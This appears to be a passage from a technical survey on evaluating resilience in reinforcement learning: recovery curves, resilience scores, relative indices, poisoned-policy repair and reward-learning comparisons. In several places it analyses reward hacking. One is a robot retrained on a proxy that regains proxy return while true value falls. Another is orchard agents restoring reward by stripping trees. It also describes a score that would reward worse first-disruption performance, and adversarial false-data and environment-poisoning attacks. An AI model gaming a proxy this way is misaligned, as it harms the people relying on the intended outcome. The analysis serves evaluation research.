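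Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR with noisier answers in the tomato task by dividing every difference in return by a temperature T. Performance was unaffected at T = 1.1 and fell at T = 2. The result at T = 1.1 is weak evidence of robustness, because the noise barely increased. A pair that the teacher ranks correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 is ranked correctly 88% of the time at T = 1.1 and 75% at T = 2. Temperature also affects close pairs most, so the same value can produce many wrong answers in one task and hardly any in another. Reporting the share of wrong answers would make results comparable across tasks.

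PBRR's loss has a particular weakness when a wrong answer contradicts the proxy's correct ranking of a pair. The third term then discourages changes to the worse trajectory's reward and steers the correction towards lowering the reward of the better one. The wrong answer stays in the data even as this penalty fades over the rounds.

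## Recovery after a disturbance

A policy's average return over a run does not show how it behaved when something went wrong partway through. A policy that collapsed and recovered within a day can have the same average as one that lost less but never regained it. To tell them apart, an evaluator plots performance over time, P(t), against a reference curve P₀(t), which shows how the same system performs without the disturbance. The evaluator can then measure:

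- the depth of loss, which is the largest gap between the curves
- the area between the curves, which is the total performance lost
- the recovery time, which is how long performance takes to return to within a set tolerance of the reference
- the recovered level, which is performance at the end as a share of the reference
- the largest tolerable stress, which is the most severe disturbance under which performance stays acceptable.

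If the disturbance starts at t_d and observation ends at t_r, the area is

$$\int_{t_d}^{t_r} \left(P_0(t) - P(t)\right)dt$$

Suppose a flood hits three delivery robots that would each otherwise earn their owner 10 a day:

| Robot | Return on days 1 to 7 | Depth | Area | Recovery time | Recovered level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 day | 100% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 | 21 | 6 days | 100% |
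| C | 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 10 | 22 | never | 80% |

After a week, B and C have lost almost the same amount. After 30 days, B's loss is still 21, but C's has grown to 68. When recovery is incomplete, the area depends on how long the evaluator keeps measuring.

Finding the largest tolerable stress takes repeated runs at increasing severity. Suppose the careful robot's crash rate rises in proportion to the severity of a storm, from 0 in dry weather to 20% in the worst storm, and the owner requires an average return of at least 5. The robot meets this requirement in storms up to about 42% as severe as the worst one, where it crashes on 8.3% of trips and its average return is 10 − 60 × 0.083 ≈ 5.

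### Comparing before and after

Evaluators sometimes use performance just before the disturbance instead of a reference curve. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated used-car dealer hit by shocks to demand and supply. It defines resistance as the average profit in the last five periods of a shock minus the average in the five periods before the shock. Recovery is the rise in profit from the first five periods of the recovery window to the last five.

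These differences mix the policy's response with the effect of the shock itself. A dealer that used fixed rules for stock and prices earned more during demand shocks than before them because more customers arrived, so its resistance was positive even though it did not adapt. A reference curve would help only if the evaluator also decided whether the extra customers count as part of the disturbance. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by exposing every policy to the same customers and shocks, so differences between policies are still informative.

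Fixed windows can also miss the lowest point. When demand and supply shocks struck together, the policy that learned both stocking and pricing earned $245,000 per period at the end of the shock, $109,000 just afterwards and $341,000 late in the recovery. Resistance leaves out the fall after the shock, while recovery counts the rebound from that fall as improvement. Cho and colleagues also report absolute profit, and the same policy earned 9.2% more under joint shocks than the best alternative that adapted only stocking or only pricing.

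### A power grid with false readings

Tjhay and colleagues apply curve measures to a trained agent that manages congestion in a simulated 14-node power grid. The disturbance is false data from an attacking program, which alters the readings the agent receives but not the grid itself, so any damage comes from the agent's decisions. One attacker imitates random sensor faults. Another estimates which changes of at most 10% would make the agent's best action look least attractive. A third uses reinforcement learning to learn when and how to attack.

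Degradation time runs from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and restoration time runs from that low to the highest reward that follows. In one example, the grid's reward fell for about 190 five-minute steps, or about 16 hours, and recovered over about 110 steps, or about nine hours.

This definition can overstate restoration time. If a robot is back at 99% of its normal return after a day but has its best day a month later, its restoration time is a month. A tolerance band around the reference curve avoids this.

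These are averages over 35 episodes, with the chance of a new sensor fault at each step in brackets:

| Attacker | Degradation time | Restoration time | Declines per 1,000 steps | Area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults (20%) | 479 | 527 | 0.64 | 47 |
| Random faults (40%) | 436 | 481 | 0.80 | 146 |
| Random faults (100%) | 431 | 405 | 0.84 | 78 |
| Estimated weak points | 476 | 467 | 0.62 | 10 |
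| Trained attacker | 424 | 518 | 0.38 | 109 |

The trained attacker was by far the most destructive. Under its attacks, the agent kept the grid running for less than 30% as long as it did without interference. Yet this attacker also caused the fewest declines and the shortest degradation time. A blackout ends the episode, so the table covers only the time before it, and ranking attackers by their rate of declines alone would make this one appear the mildest.

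Average recovery times can mislead when they leave out runs that never recover. Sharmin, Camur and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption*, trained one of their routing policies in two ways. The first version recovered in 30% of runs, taking 12.7 steps on average in those runs. The second recovered in 77% of runs and took 45.5 steps. The first looks faster, probably because its average includes only the easiest runs. Reports of recovery time should therefore always include the share of runs that recovered.

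The area of 10 for the second grid attacker also needs careful interpretation, because the gap between the reward curves exceeded 8 in both directions and gains cancelled losses. Whether they should cancel depends on the task. A robot that delivers yesterday's parcels today has made up part of the loss, but extra deliveries next week don't help a patient whose medicine came too late. In the second case, the evaluator should add up only the shortfalls.

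### A resilience score for groups

A single number is convenient for ranking systems, but it requires deciding how to combine depth, duration and different kinds of failure. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, propose a score for groups of agents whose joint welfare is under threat. They start with several indicators of welfare, such as how much food is left and how equally the agents share it. Each indicator must increase as conditions improve and has its own reference curve.

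For one indicator and one disruption, the loss phase runs from the disruption at t_d to the lowest point at t_f, and the recovery phase from t_f to t_r. The failure profile F and recovery profile G are ratios of areas under the two curves:

$$F = \frac{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} P_0(t)\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P_0(t)\,dt}$$

A profile of 1 means that performance matched the reference on average. The score weights each profile by how long its phase lasted:

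$$J = \frac{t_d + F\,(t_f - t_d) + G\,(t_r - t_f)}{t_r}$$

The first term counts the time before the disruption as perfect performance, so the same response from the group scores higher when the disruption comes later. Suppose the loss phase lasts 100 steps with a profile of 0.5, and the recovery phase lasts 400 steps with a profile of 0.8. If the disruption comes at step 500, the score is (500 + 50 + 320)/1,000 = 0.87. If it comes at step 100, the score is (100 + 50 + 320)/600 = 0.78.

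Counting the quiet time makes sense if a system can postpone failures, for example through maintenance, but in an experiment the researcher chooses when the disruption happens. Leaving out the quiet time gives 370/500 = 0.74 in both cases, which measures only the response to the disruption.

### Credit for improving

If there are several disruptions, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine successive scores J₁ and J₂ by

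$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\left(1 + J_2 - J_1\right)$$

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. They apply the rule repeatedly until one number remains. The purpose is to reward groups that learn from a disruption and penalise those that it weakens. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56.

The rule has an odd consequence. A group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.8, less than the group that did worse the first time and no better the second. Multiplying out the formula gives

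$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(J_1 - J_1^2 + J_2 + J_2^2\right)$$

The part of the combined score that depends on J₁ is largest at J₁ = 0.5. Above that, handling the first disruption better lowers the score, so training agents to maximise it would reward them for doing worse on the first disruption.

Scores can also rise because of timing, without any learning. The paper defines t_d as the time of the incident. If that means time since the start of the run, later disruptions automatically score higher. For example, suppose a group responds identically to disruptions at steps 50 and 250, each time with a loss phase of 50 steps at 0.5 and a recovery phase of 100 steps at 0.8. Its scores are 0.78 and 0.89, and the combined score is 0.92, although the group has learned nothing. Scoring each disruption separately, without the quiet time, would show that the responses were identical.

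The last step combines the indicators by their harmonic mean, which is the number of indicators divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.3}} = 0.60$$

The arithmetic mean would be 0.75. With the harmonic mean, good results elsewhere do little to offset a collapse in one part of welfare, and a zero on any indicator makes the total zero. This suits indicators that are all essential, but it also makes the total very sensitive to errors in the lowest one.

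### Trained agents and language models in an orchard

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the score in one situation from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations. Agents eat apples that regrow faster when more apples remain on the tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears. Each agent gains by eating now, but the group is worse off if they all do. The indicators were apples per agent, trees per agent, hunger and equality of consumption.

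One set of agents learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each apple eaten. The others used the language model GPT-4 to plan from written descriptions of their surroundings, with no training in the orchard. The researchers tried two kinds of disruption:

| Disruption | Variations | Which agents scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Apples vanish, with at least one left on each tree | Each apple vanishes with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, at one, two or three moments | Trained agents, in general |
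| Two greedy bots join the harvest | A short, medium or long stay | Language-model agents, at all three lengths |

The researchers suggest that the trained agents coped better with scarcity because they had experienced low apple counts in training. The language-model agents did not seem to understand how their harvesting would exhaust the trees. After the bots left, however, the trained agents kept harvesting at the same rate, while the language-model agents changed their behaviour and apple numbers moved back towards the reference. A method can therefore be more resilient to one kind of disruption but less resilient to another, a difference that would be lost by averaging over both.

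Scores generally fell as the disruptions became larger or more frequent. But with two rounds of vanishing apples, the trained agents scored higher when each apple vanished with probability 0.5 than 0.3. At 0.3, they scored higher after three rounds than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the second result to the credit for improving. It could also come from the timing effect, or from chance, since their curves average only five episodes. The researchers call their results preliminary, and the findings about GPT-4 agents are weak evidence about newer language models.

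*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) applies the same method to compare people with language models. It replaces hunger with satiation so that a higher number is clearly better. It treats scores above 1 as exceptional recovery or an improvement after the disruption.

### How much effort recovery takes

Two robots can finish the same task after a disturbance, one by making a small correction and the other by repeatedly backtracking and replanning. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures this difference for ten systems that use language models to control a simulated household robot. The test covers 400 tasks, such as finding and moving objects, with disturbances to the surroundings and the instructions.

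Its recovery cost adds up the extra effort from the moment a robot departs from normal progress until it is back on course:

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*}\,g_t$$

Here g_t combines the extra planning, movement, and delay or risk compared with undisturbed runs at the same stage of the task. Δτ_t is how long the step took, τ* is how long it normally takes, and W is the normal amount of work left when the disturbance began. Disturbances raised the average cost from 11.6 to 36.3.

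Dividing by W makes the recovery cost look worse when a disturbance comes late, while the cooperative score looks better. For example, five steps of normal length with an excess effort of 2 give a recovery cost of 1 if 10 units of work remain, and 5 if only 2 remain.

The study also measures instability, which is how strongly a small change, such as rewording the instruction, alters the course of the task. Its third measure is stress capacity, the largest tolerable stress on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for half of the systems:

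| System | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed almost equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times as high, a difference that success rates alone would not reveal. Overall, CoPAL still used about 10% more simulation steps than Reflexion. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of all ten systems but also one of the lowest success rates, so a low recovery cost alone is not a reason to prefer a system.

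Improving one measure often harmed another. A monitor that interrupts pointless waiting raised completion in stress tests from 83% to 92% but raised the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. Better feedback after failures cut the recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but completion fell from 89% to 82%. Which change is worthwhile depends on the deployment. A hospital robot that must finish its task may justify a high recovery cost, while a robot working among people may need to avoid the extra movement.

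Stress capacity is less strict than its name suggests. The study divides several results, including progress, recovery cost and safety, by their thresholds so that 1 is just acceptable. It then averages the K lowest ratios:

$$M(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{(j)}(\lambda) - 1, \qquad \lambda^* = \sup\{\lambda : M(\lambda) \ge 0\}$$

If K is 2 and the two lowest ratios are 0.8 and 1.3, M is 0.05 and the system passes, even if the 0.8 is the safety ratio. The definition also uses the highest stress level the system passes, even if it failed at a lower one. An evaluator who needs a safety limit should require every ratio to be at least 1 and stop at the first failure.

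### Scores relative to a policy's own baseline

Most resilience scores divide a policy's disturbed performance by its own normal performance. This isolates the effect of the disturbance, but it can favor a policy that performs poorly even in normal conditions. Suppose a careful delivery robot normally earns 10 a day, while an idle one makes a safe delivery on one day in ten and otherwise stays parked, earning an average of 1 a day. A flood lowers the careful robot's return to 8 and leaves the idle robot's at 1. The idle robot scores 1 and the careful robot 0.8, although the careful robot still earns eight times as much.

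Sharmin and colleagues found a realistic case in their simulated freight network of 15 hubs. Their resilience index divides the amount delivered after a hurricane by each policy's own rate before it:

| Routing policy | Resilience index | Total freight delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with local value estimates | 1.044 | 262,090 |
| Simple rule | 1.043 | 232,636 |
| Rule with several criteria | 1.053 | 250,266 |
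| Learned, with a central value estimate | 1.018 | 201,895 |

The first two policies have practically the same index, but one delivers 12.7% more freight. The last policy's index is also above 1, which nominally means full recovery, but it delivers 23% less freight than the first. Among the first three policies, the differences in freight were statistically significant, but none of the differences in the index was. When demand quadrupled, the first policy had a higher index than the rule with several criteria (1.105 against 1.085) but delivered less freight (373,287 against 382,186).

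Sharmin and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the index, because it measures what its designers intended. Their view is fair as long as nobody uses the index to choose a policy. They recommend reporting the index alongside absolute results.

An evaluator can also keep both pieces of information by splitting a policy's shortfall from the best undisturbed performance, P_best:

$$P_{\text{best}} - P = (P_{\text{best}} - P_0) + (P_0 - P)$$

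The first bracket is how far the policy's undisturbed return falls below the best return, and the second is how much further the disturbance lowers it. If the best return is 10, the timid robot's shortfall is 9 + 0 and the careful robot's is 0 + 2.

Differences also work better than ratios when returns are negative. The hurried robot earns −2 in rain. If a flood lowers this to −4, dividing by the reference of −2 gives 2, as though performance had doubled.

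The orchard scores are relative in the same way. They compare agents' behaviour after the bots arrived with the same agents' undisturbed behaviour, so the language-model agents' higher scores do not show that they kept more apples or trees than the trained agents.

### Repairing a policy poisoned in training

A disturbance can also occur before deployment. In an environment-poisoning attack, an attacker changes physical conditions during training, such as the friction of a surface, so that the agent learns a policy they chose. The agent then performs badly in the real environment from the first step. Because it has no earlier period of normal performance, recovery has to be measured against the performance of a policy trained without interference.

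Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, restore such a policy in three stages:

1. In preparation, several separate training systems help a shared server learn a general model of how their environments work. The server learns a starting point that adapts quickly to new conditions, an approach called meta-learning.
2. In diagnosis, the poisoned agent adapts this model with a small amount of experience from the real environment.
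3. In recovery, the agent uses the adapted model to imagine the results of its actions, and improves its policy or plans ahead accordingly.

In a 5 × 5 grid world with hills, the agent recovered after two episodes of real experience. The method still worked when attackers poisoned half of the ten training systems, and it lost only a little performance when they poisoned all ten. A simpler version that averaged the systems' models failed completely with all ten poisoned.

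The second test was Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker fixed the pole length at 0.5 in training, while the real lengths ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Agents that planned with the shared model scored much better than poisoned agents without it. Agents that learned a policy directly, without planning, came close to the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. When these agents instead tried to recover with a model built only from their own data, they did worse than if they had kept the poisoned policy. Because a recovery attempt can make performance worse, an evaluator should compare every recovery method with doing nothing.

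Xu and colleagues assume that the server is secure and that the agent knows the reward, though they note that the reward could be learned. The attacks change how the environment responds, not the reward. If an attacker or an honest mistake had corrupted the reward instead, the same three stages would help the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### When the wrong return recovers

Every measure in this section is limited by the choice of quantity plotted in the performance curve. Suppose a delivery robot has settled on careful driving, and a road closure makes its deliveries late. A late delivery is worth 7 both to the owner and under the designer's proxy. The robot retrains on the proxy and learns to hurry, which makes up the lost time but carries the usual risk of a crash.

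| Stage | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closure, careful driving | 10 | 10 |
| After the closure, careful but late | 7 | 7 |
| After retraining, hurried driving | 10.3 | 4 |

The robot has recovered to 103% of its former level on the proxy curve but fallen to 40% on the intended curve, and half of that loss came from the retraining. A faster learner would have a better recovery time but would also start crashing sooner.

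Disturbances make this failure more likely because they push an agent to leave familiar behaviour, where somebody may have checked the proxy, and search for alternatives. Something similar can happen in the orchard, where agents that respond to scarcity by stripping the remaining trees restore their reward for a while, since it counts only apples eaten. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also measure success by the number of surviving trees, which would fall.

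The reward used in training may also be only weakly related to the resilience measured afterwards. Sharmin and colleagues reward each shipment for progress towards its destination and for avoiding crowded routes, and acknowledge that this reward may not match their final index. One version of their centrally trained policy earned more training reward than the policy with local value estimates (3,085 against 2,907) but scored only 0.811 on the index, mainly because queues in the test were much longer than those in training. In their 2026 paper, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues instead learn rewards from whole runs ranked by resilience.

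An evaluator who cannot score the intended outcome can still check whether behaviour has recovered along with the reward. Tjhay and colleagues compare the states of the disturbed and undisturbed grids by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. In one episode under the trained attacker, the grid returned to its undisturbed state about 20 steps after a large drop, but took about 200 steps after a smaller one. The measure would not detect a doubling of every value in the grid, because the similarity would stay at 1.

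For the delivery robot, a simpler check is the share of fast trips, which rises from 0 to 100% while the proxy return appears to go back to normal. This change does not prove that anything is wrong, because a robot that had found a safe detour would also drive differently. But it identifies the trips that a person should look at before accepting that the robot has recovered.

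## Comparing reward-learning methods by resilience

Researchers can use a resilience score to learn a reward as well as to judge a finished policy. In *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked runs of a simulated orchard by how resilient the agents were to a shock, and learned a reward from the ranking. They then compared agents trained on this reward with agents trained on hand-written rewards.

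### From ranked runs to a reward

The orchard is a simpler version of the one in the 2024 paper. Two agents move on an 8 × 8 grid with one tree of 16 apples. The researchers recorded 500 runs of 1,000 steps in which the agents moved at random. At step 500 of each run, some apples vanished, though at least one always stayed on the tree.

Runs were ranked from highest to lowest by a resilience score based on four indicators: apples eaten by each agent, apples left, inequality, and hunger (how long agents wait between apples). Because the agents were moving at random, much of the difference between runs came from chance events, such as how many apples the shock removed.

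The learned reward R(s) assigns a number to each state, and a run's total should be higher if the run was more resilient. Margin-based learning penalises every pair in which the better run i does not lead the worse run j by at least a margin δ:

$$\max\left(0,\ \delta - \left(\sum_{s \in \tau_i} R(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_j} R(s)\right)\right)$$

The margin is either 1 for every pair or the difference between the two resilience scores. Suppose two runs have resilience scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the current reward gives them totals of 5.0 and 4.9. The penalty is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 with the fixed margin and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 with the variable one. Once the more resilient run's total is higher by at least the margin, the pair stops influencing the reward.

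Probabilistic learning applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole runs. A lead of 0.1 gives the better run a 52% probability of winning, and training raises the probability of the observed ranking. Every pair keeps some influence, however large the lead. The researchers expect this to cope better with noisy rankings. In long runs, though, small advantages can produce extreme probabilities. An advantage of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, which gives the better run a probability of winning above 99.99%.

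### Choosing among 27 rewards

The margin-based method had six variants, with two kinds of margin and three ways of picking pairs (at random, from neighbours in the ranking, or a mixture). The probabilistic method had three variants. The researchers created 27 configurations by combining each of these nine variants with three forms of reward: a weighted sum of hand-crafted features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network. Agents trained either on the learned reward alone or on a hybrid that also rewarded each agent for the apples it ate.

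The first test used the same kind of shock as the ranked runs. Several probabilistic rewards led to high resilience but very cautious agents, which preserved the apples and ate few of them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore judged the rewards on four criteria together: high resilience, high return, few episodes in which the agents ate the last apple, and low variance between episodes. They chose a margin-based hybrid with hand-crafted features.

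Those features already encode much of the solution, because they encourage agents to keep apart and to stand where apples are plentiful. The researchers acknowledge that this form of reward depends most on expert knowledge, and suspect that 500 runs were too few for the other two forms. They say that the features do not automatically produce good policies without the resilience rankings. A useful control would be to learn weights for the same features from runs ranked by apples eaten, which would show how much the resilience score adds.

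Choosing the best of many candidates also exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 27 rewards were equally good and each measured score had an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.10 above the true value. The researchers removed this bias by testing the winner again on fresh episodes.

### Results under new disruptions

Each episode of the second test lasted 5,000 steps and included three shocks. Apples vanished at step 1,250, regrowth slowed from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. The last two kinds of shock were not used in ranking or selection. The first differed from the earlier shock mainly in its timing.

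The researchers compared the hybrid agents with random agents, standard PPO agents that received a reward of 1 per apple, and agents trained with QMIX, which learns to combine the agents' individual values into one value for the group. They raised QMIX's reward to 10 per apple because its agents had drifted to areas without apples when the reward was 1.

The hybrid agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of 500 episodes. Their resilience was significantly higher than that of the random and PPO agents, but not significantly different from QMIX's. They ate more apples than all three alternatives, and their episodes lasted longer. QMIX did well only on resilience, possibly in part because that score is relative.

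The researchers then repeated the procedure on a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three trees, each of which disappeared for good once it was bare. They learned the reward from 400 random runs and tested the agents for 50 episodes, with one shock at step 300:

| Agents | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 22.93 ± 4.77 | 1,923 ± 263 | 6 of 50 |
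| Standard PPO | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 16.74 ± 4.50 | 1,450 ± 625 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.274 ± 0.293 | 14.51 ± 3.47 | 760 ± 361 | 50 of 50 |

Hybrid scored higher than PPO on resilience, 0.889 against 0.814, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the figures after ± are standard deviations and the episodes are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.24, so hybrid could be much more resilient than PPO or slightly less. The researchers would have needed about 525 episodes for each method, rather than 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.075. The gains in apples eaten and episode length were significant even with 50 episodes.

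### Judging a reward by the score that shaped it

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use the same resilience score to rank the training data and to evaluate the trained agents. They argue that this is not directly circular because the agents never receive the score, only a reward that depends on the current state.

The reply rules out agents optimising the score directly, but a fault in the score can still affect them through the ranking. If the score is too high for some behaviour, runs that contain it rank higher, the learned reward favours it, and the final evaluation counts it as a success. This is a practical concern because the over-cautious agents scored well on resilience, and the researchers had to use other measures to reject them.

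Some of those other measures are closely tied to the resilience score, which includes apples eaten and apples left among its indicators. Episode length and the last-apple rate largely reflect the same event, because an episode ends when the apples run out. The most convincing result is the number of apples eaten. Standard PPO agents were trained to maximize this number, yet they ate fewer apples than the hybrid agents. This supports the claim that the hybrid reward helped, even if the resilience score is set aside.

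The formula printed in the 2026 paper also makes the score harder to reproduce. It defines the failure and recovery profiles as integrals of disturbed performance divided by baseline performance, without dividing by the length of the phase. For the previous section's example with a shock at step 500, it gives 133.5 instead of 0.87. Since the paper describes 1 as matching the baseline and reports scores such as 0.889, the researchers presumably divided by the phase length somewhere in the calculation.

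One way to compare a disturbed run with its baseline is to divide the area under its curve by the area under the baseline curve, as Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did in their 2024 version. Another is to average the ratio of the two curves over time, which can give a different result. Suppose the baseline is 10 apples for the first half of a phase and 2 for the second, and the disturbed run has 5 and then 2. The ratio of areas is 7/12, or 0.58, while the average ratio is 0.75. The average ratio is also undefined if the baseline falls to zero, as it does when undisturbed agents strip the tree.

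### Learning the resilience metric itself

Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan (2025), in *ARM-IRL*, go a step further and learn the metric. Operators of a power grid care about several things at once, including response time, cost and spare routes, and the importance of each changes with the situation. ARM-IRL looks for a combined metric of the form

$$R_{\text{adapt}}(t,s) = \sum_i w_i(t,s)\,R_i(t,s)$$

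where each R_i is an existing measure and its weight w_i depends on the time t and the state s. In the experiments, a neural network takes the place of the weighted sum. It learns by AIRL from the actions of an expert, and the result serves both as the resilience metric and as the reward for training a policy.

The experts were algorithms. One redirected data around routers under attack by choosing the next router with the fewest dropped packets. The other operated switches in a simulated 123-node power network to restore power to critical customers after up to three lines had failed. A third task combined the two, so an attack on the data network could block a command to a switch.

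Sahu and colleagues judged each method by the average number of steps it took to reach the goal. They compared AIRL with behavioural cloning, GAIL, PPO and DAgger, which asks an expert to correct the learner in states the learner has reached. On a network of eight routers, AIRL did best with 30,000 training samples, while GAIL needed almost 300,000. In the combined task, GAIL did badly, and AIRL with 150,000 samples took fewer steps than the expert. However, the methods did not all have the same teacher, since DAgger's corrections in the routing task came from a policy trained with PPO.

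Counting steps to the goal avoids the circularity of the orchard study because the count does not depend on the learned reward. But it measures only recovery time. A policy that restores power in five steps scores the same whether one customer or a thousand waited.

Sahu and colleagues also don't establish that the learned function is a good resilience metric. They plotted parts of it and found sensible patterns, such as a higher value when more critical customers had power. But AIRL recovers a reward only up to a constant, so an operator who reads "3" on the metric cannot tell whether the grid is in good shape. They want a metric that stays valid under all kinds of threat, but theirs depends on actions as well as states, so by Fu and colleagues' result it cannot transfer to all dynamics. They also acknowledge that their algorithmic experts may not be optimal in the combined task.

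### Contests between kinds of feedback

The orchard study compares a learned reward with hand-written ones, so it does not show whether rankings, demonstrations or some other source of rewards produces the most resilient agents. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, come closer to such a contest, although they test noise and not recovery from shocks. They simulated six kinds of feedback:

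- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such groups.

Metz and colleagues generated five datasets of 10,000 clips or groups each, trained agents in ten environments, and used the same policy-learning algorithm throughout. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise in two walking and running tasks, rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings or comparisons. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the reward model from relying too much on pairs that were nearly equal.

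They also found that a reward's correlation with the true reward did not predict how well agents performed after training on it. In one task agents came close to expert performance despite a low correlation, and in another they did poorly despite a high one. Ranking the six kinds of feedback by correlation alone could therefore have put the wrong one first.

The comparison is unequal even when each method gets the same number of labels, because some types of label carry more information than others. A choice between two clips carries at most 1 bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A description in this experiment was an average of the true reward, which people could hardly supply so precisely. Metz and colleagues accept that real descriptions would be difficult to collect.

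Equal noise is just as hard to define. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others, so people make more mistakes with them. In its experiments, which included a user study, estimating the noise level separately for each kind of feedback improved the learned reward. A fair test would use error rates measured in people, even if that means a higher rate for demonstrations than for comparisons.

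A method's resilience also depends on the type of label error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a language-model reward on graded preferences. When the researchers shifted the labels systematically, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 as the shift went from 25% to 100%. Random errors lowered scores more, especially on reasoning and difficult chat questions. A claim that a method is "robust to 25% noise" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of noise.

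In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), two methods learned from comparisons how costly unsafe behaviour was. These are the distances between the learned and true distributions of cost in a navigation task, where lower is better:

| Wrong labels | PbCRL | Bradley-Terry baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
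| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

PbCRL, the paper's proposed method, performs far better than the baseline with clean labels and slightly worse at 30% label noise. The gap at 30% is small, so it is safer to conclude that PbCRL loses its advantage than that the baseline is better. Tests that stopped at 10% noise would not have shown this.

A method can also work with simulated labels but fail with labels from people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared methods that choose which questions to ask with versions that ask at random. With simulated labels and 12 seeds, its own method matched or beat the others in most tasks. With labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods did better than its random version. The researchers suspect that the annotators disagreed in ways the models could not represent.

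### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison should give every method the same resources, not just the same number of labels. In the orchard, collecting the ranked runs took 500 × 1,000 steps, as many as training each set of agents afterwards. The comparison should count both, along with the work of trying 27 configurations. It should also account for the variety of environments, because the work of Villin and colleagues implies that 100 demonstrations from ten sufficiently different environments can be more useful than 100 from one.

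Comparisons also need to account for tuning. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 evaluations of cooperating agents, covering 18 tasks, 34 settings of the training algorithm, 5 seeds and 27 test conditions. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Choosing the best settings for each task improved resilience by 60% on average. A new method tuned this way could easily beat an untuned baseline without being a better method.

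The score used for the final comparison has to be kept out of training, including decisions about settings and when to stop. Li and colleagues recommend saving the version of a policy with the best combined result for normal performance, robustness and resilience. They point out that this version can never do worse on that combined measure than the version from the end of training. Part of the reported gain therefore comes from the selection, and an evaluator would need to test the policy on new disturbances to find out how much of the gain remains.

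Those disturbances should differ from the earlier ones in kind as well as in timing and strength. Li and colleagues found that policies robust to disturbed actions were not necessarily robust to disturbed observations, and that policies that handled a small disturbance to all agents could fail under a large disturbance to one agent. Evaluators should report results for each kind of disturbance separately, since an average depends on how many of each kind they included.

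One new environment is too few to test a finished reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) draws 100 random combinations of dynamics and discount factor. For each one, it finds the best policy under the learned reward and measures that policy's loss under the true reward, as a share of the best possible return. This percentage becomes unstable when the best return is close to zero, so an evaluator should also report the absolute figures, as with relative resilience scores.

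Finally, the comparison needs many separate training runs, because 500 episodes with one trained policy describe only that policy. Suppose that average returns vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2, and that returns vary between episodes of the same policy with a standard deviation of 6. The total number of episodes is the same in each row:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the method's average return |
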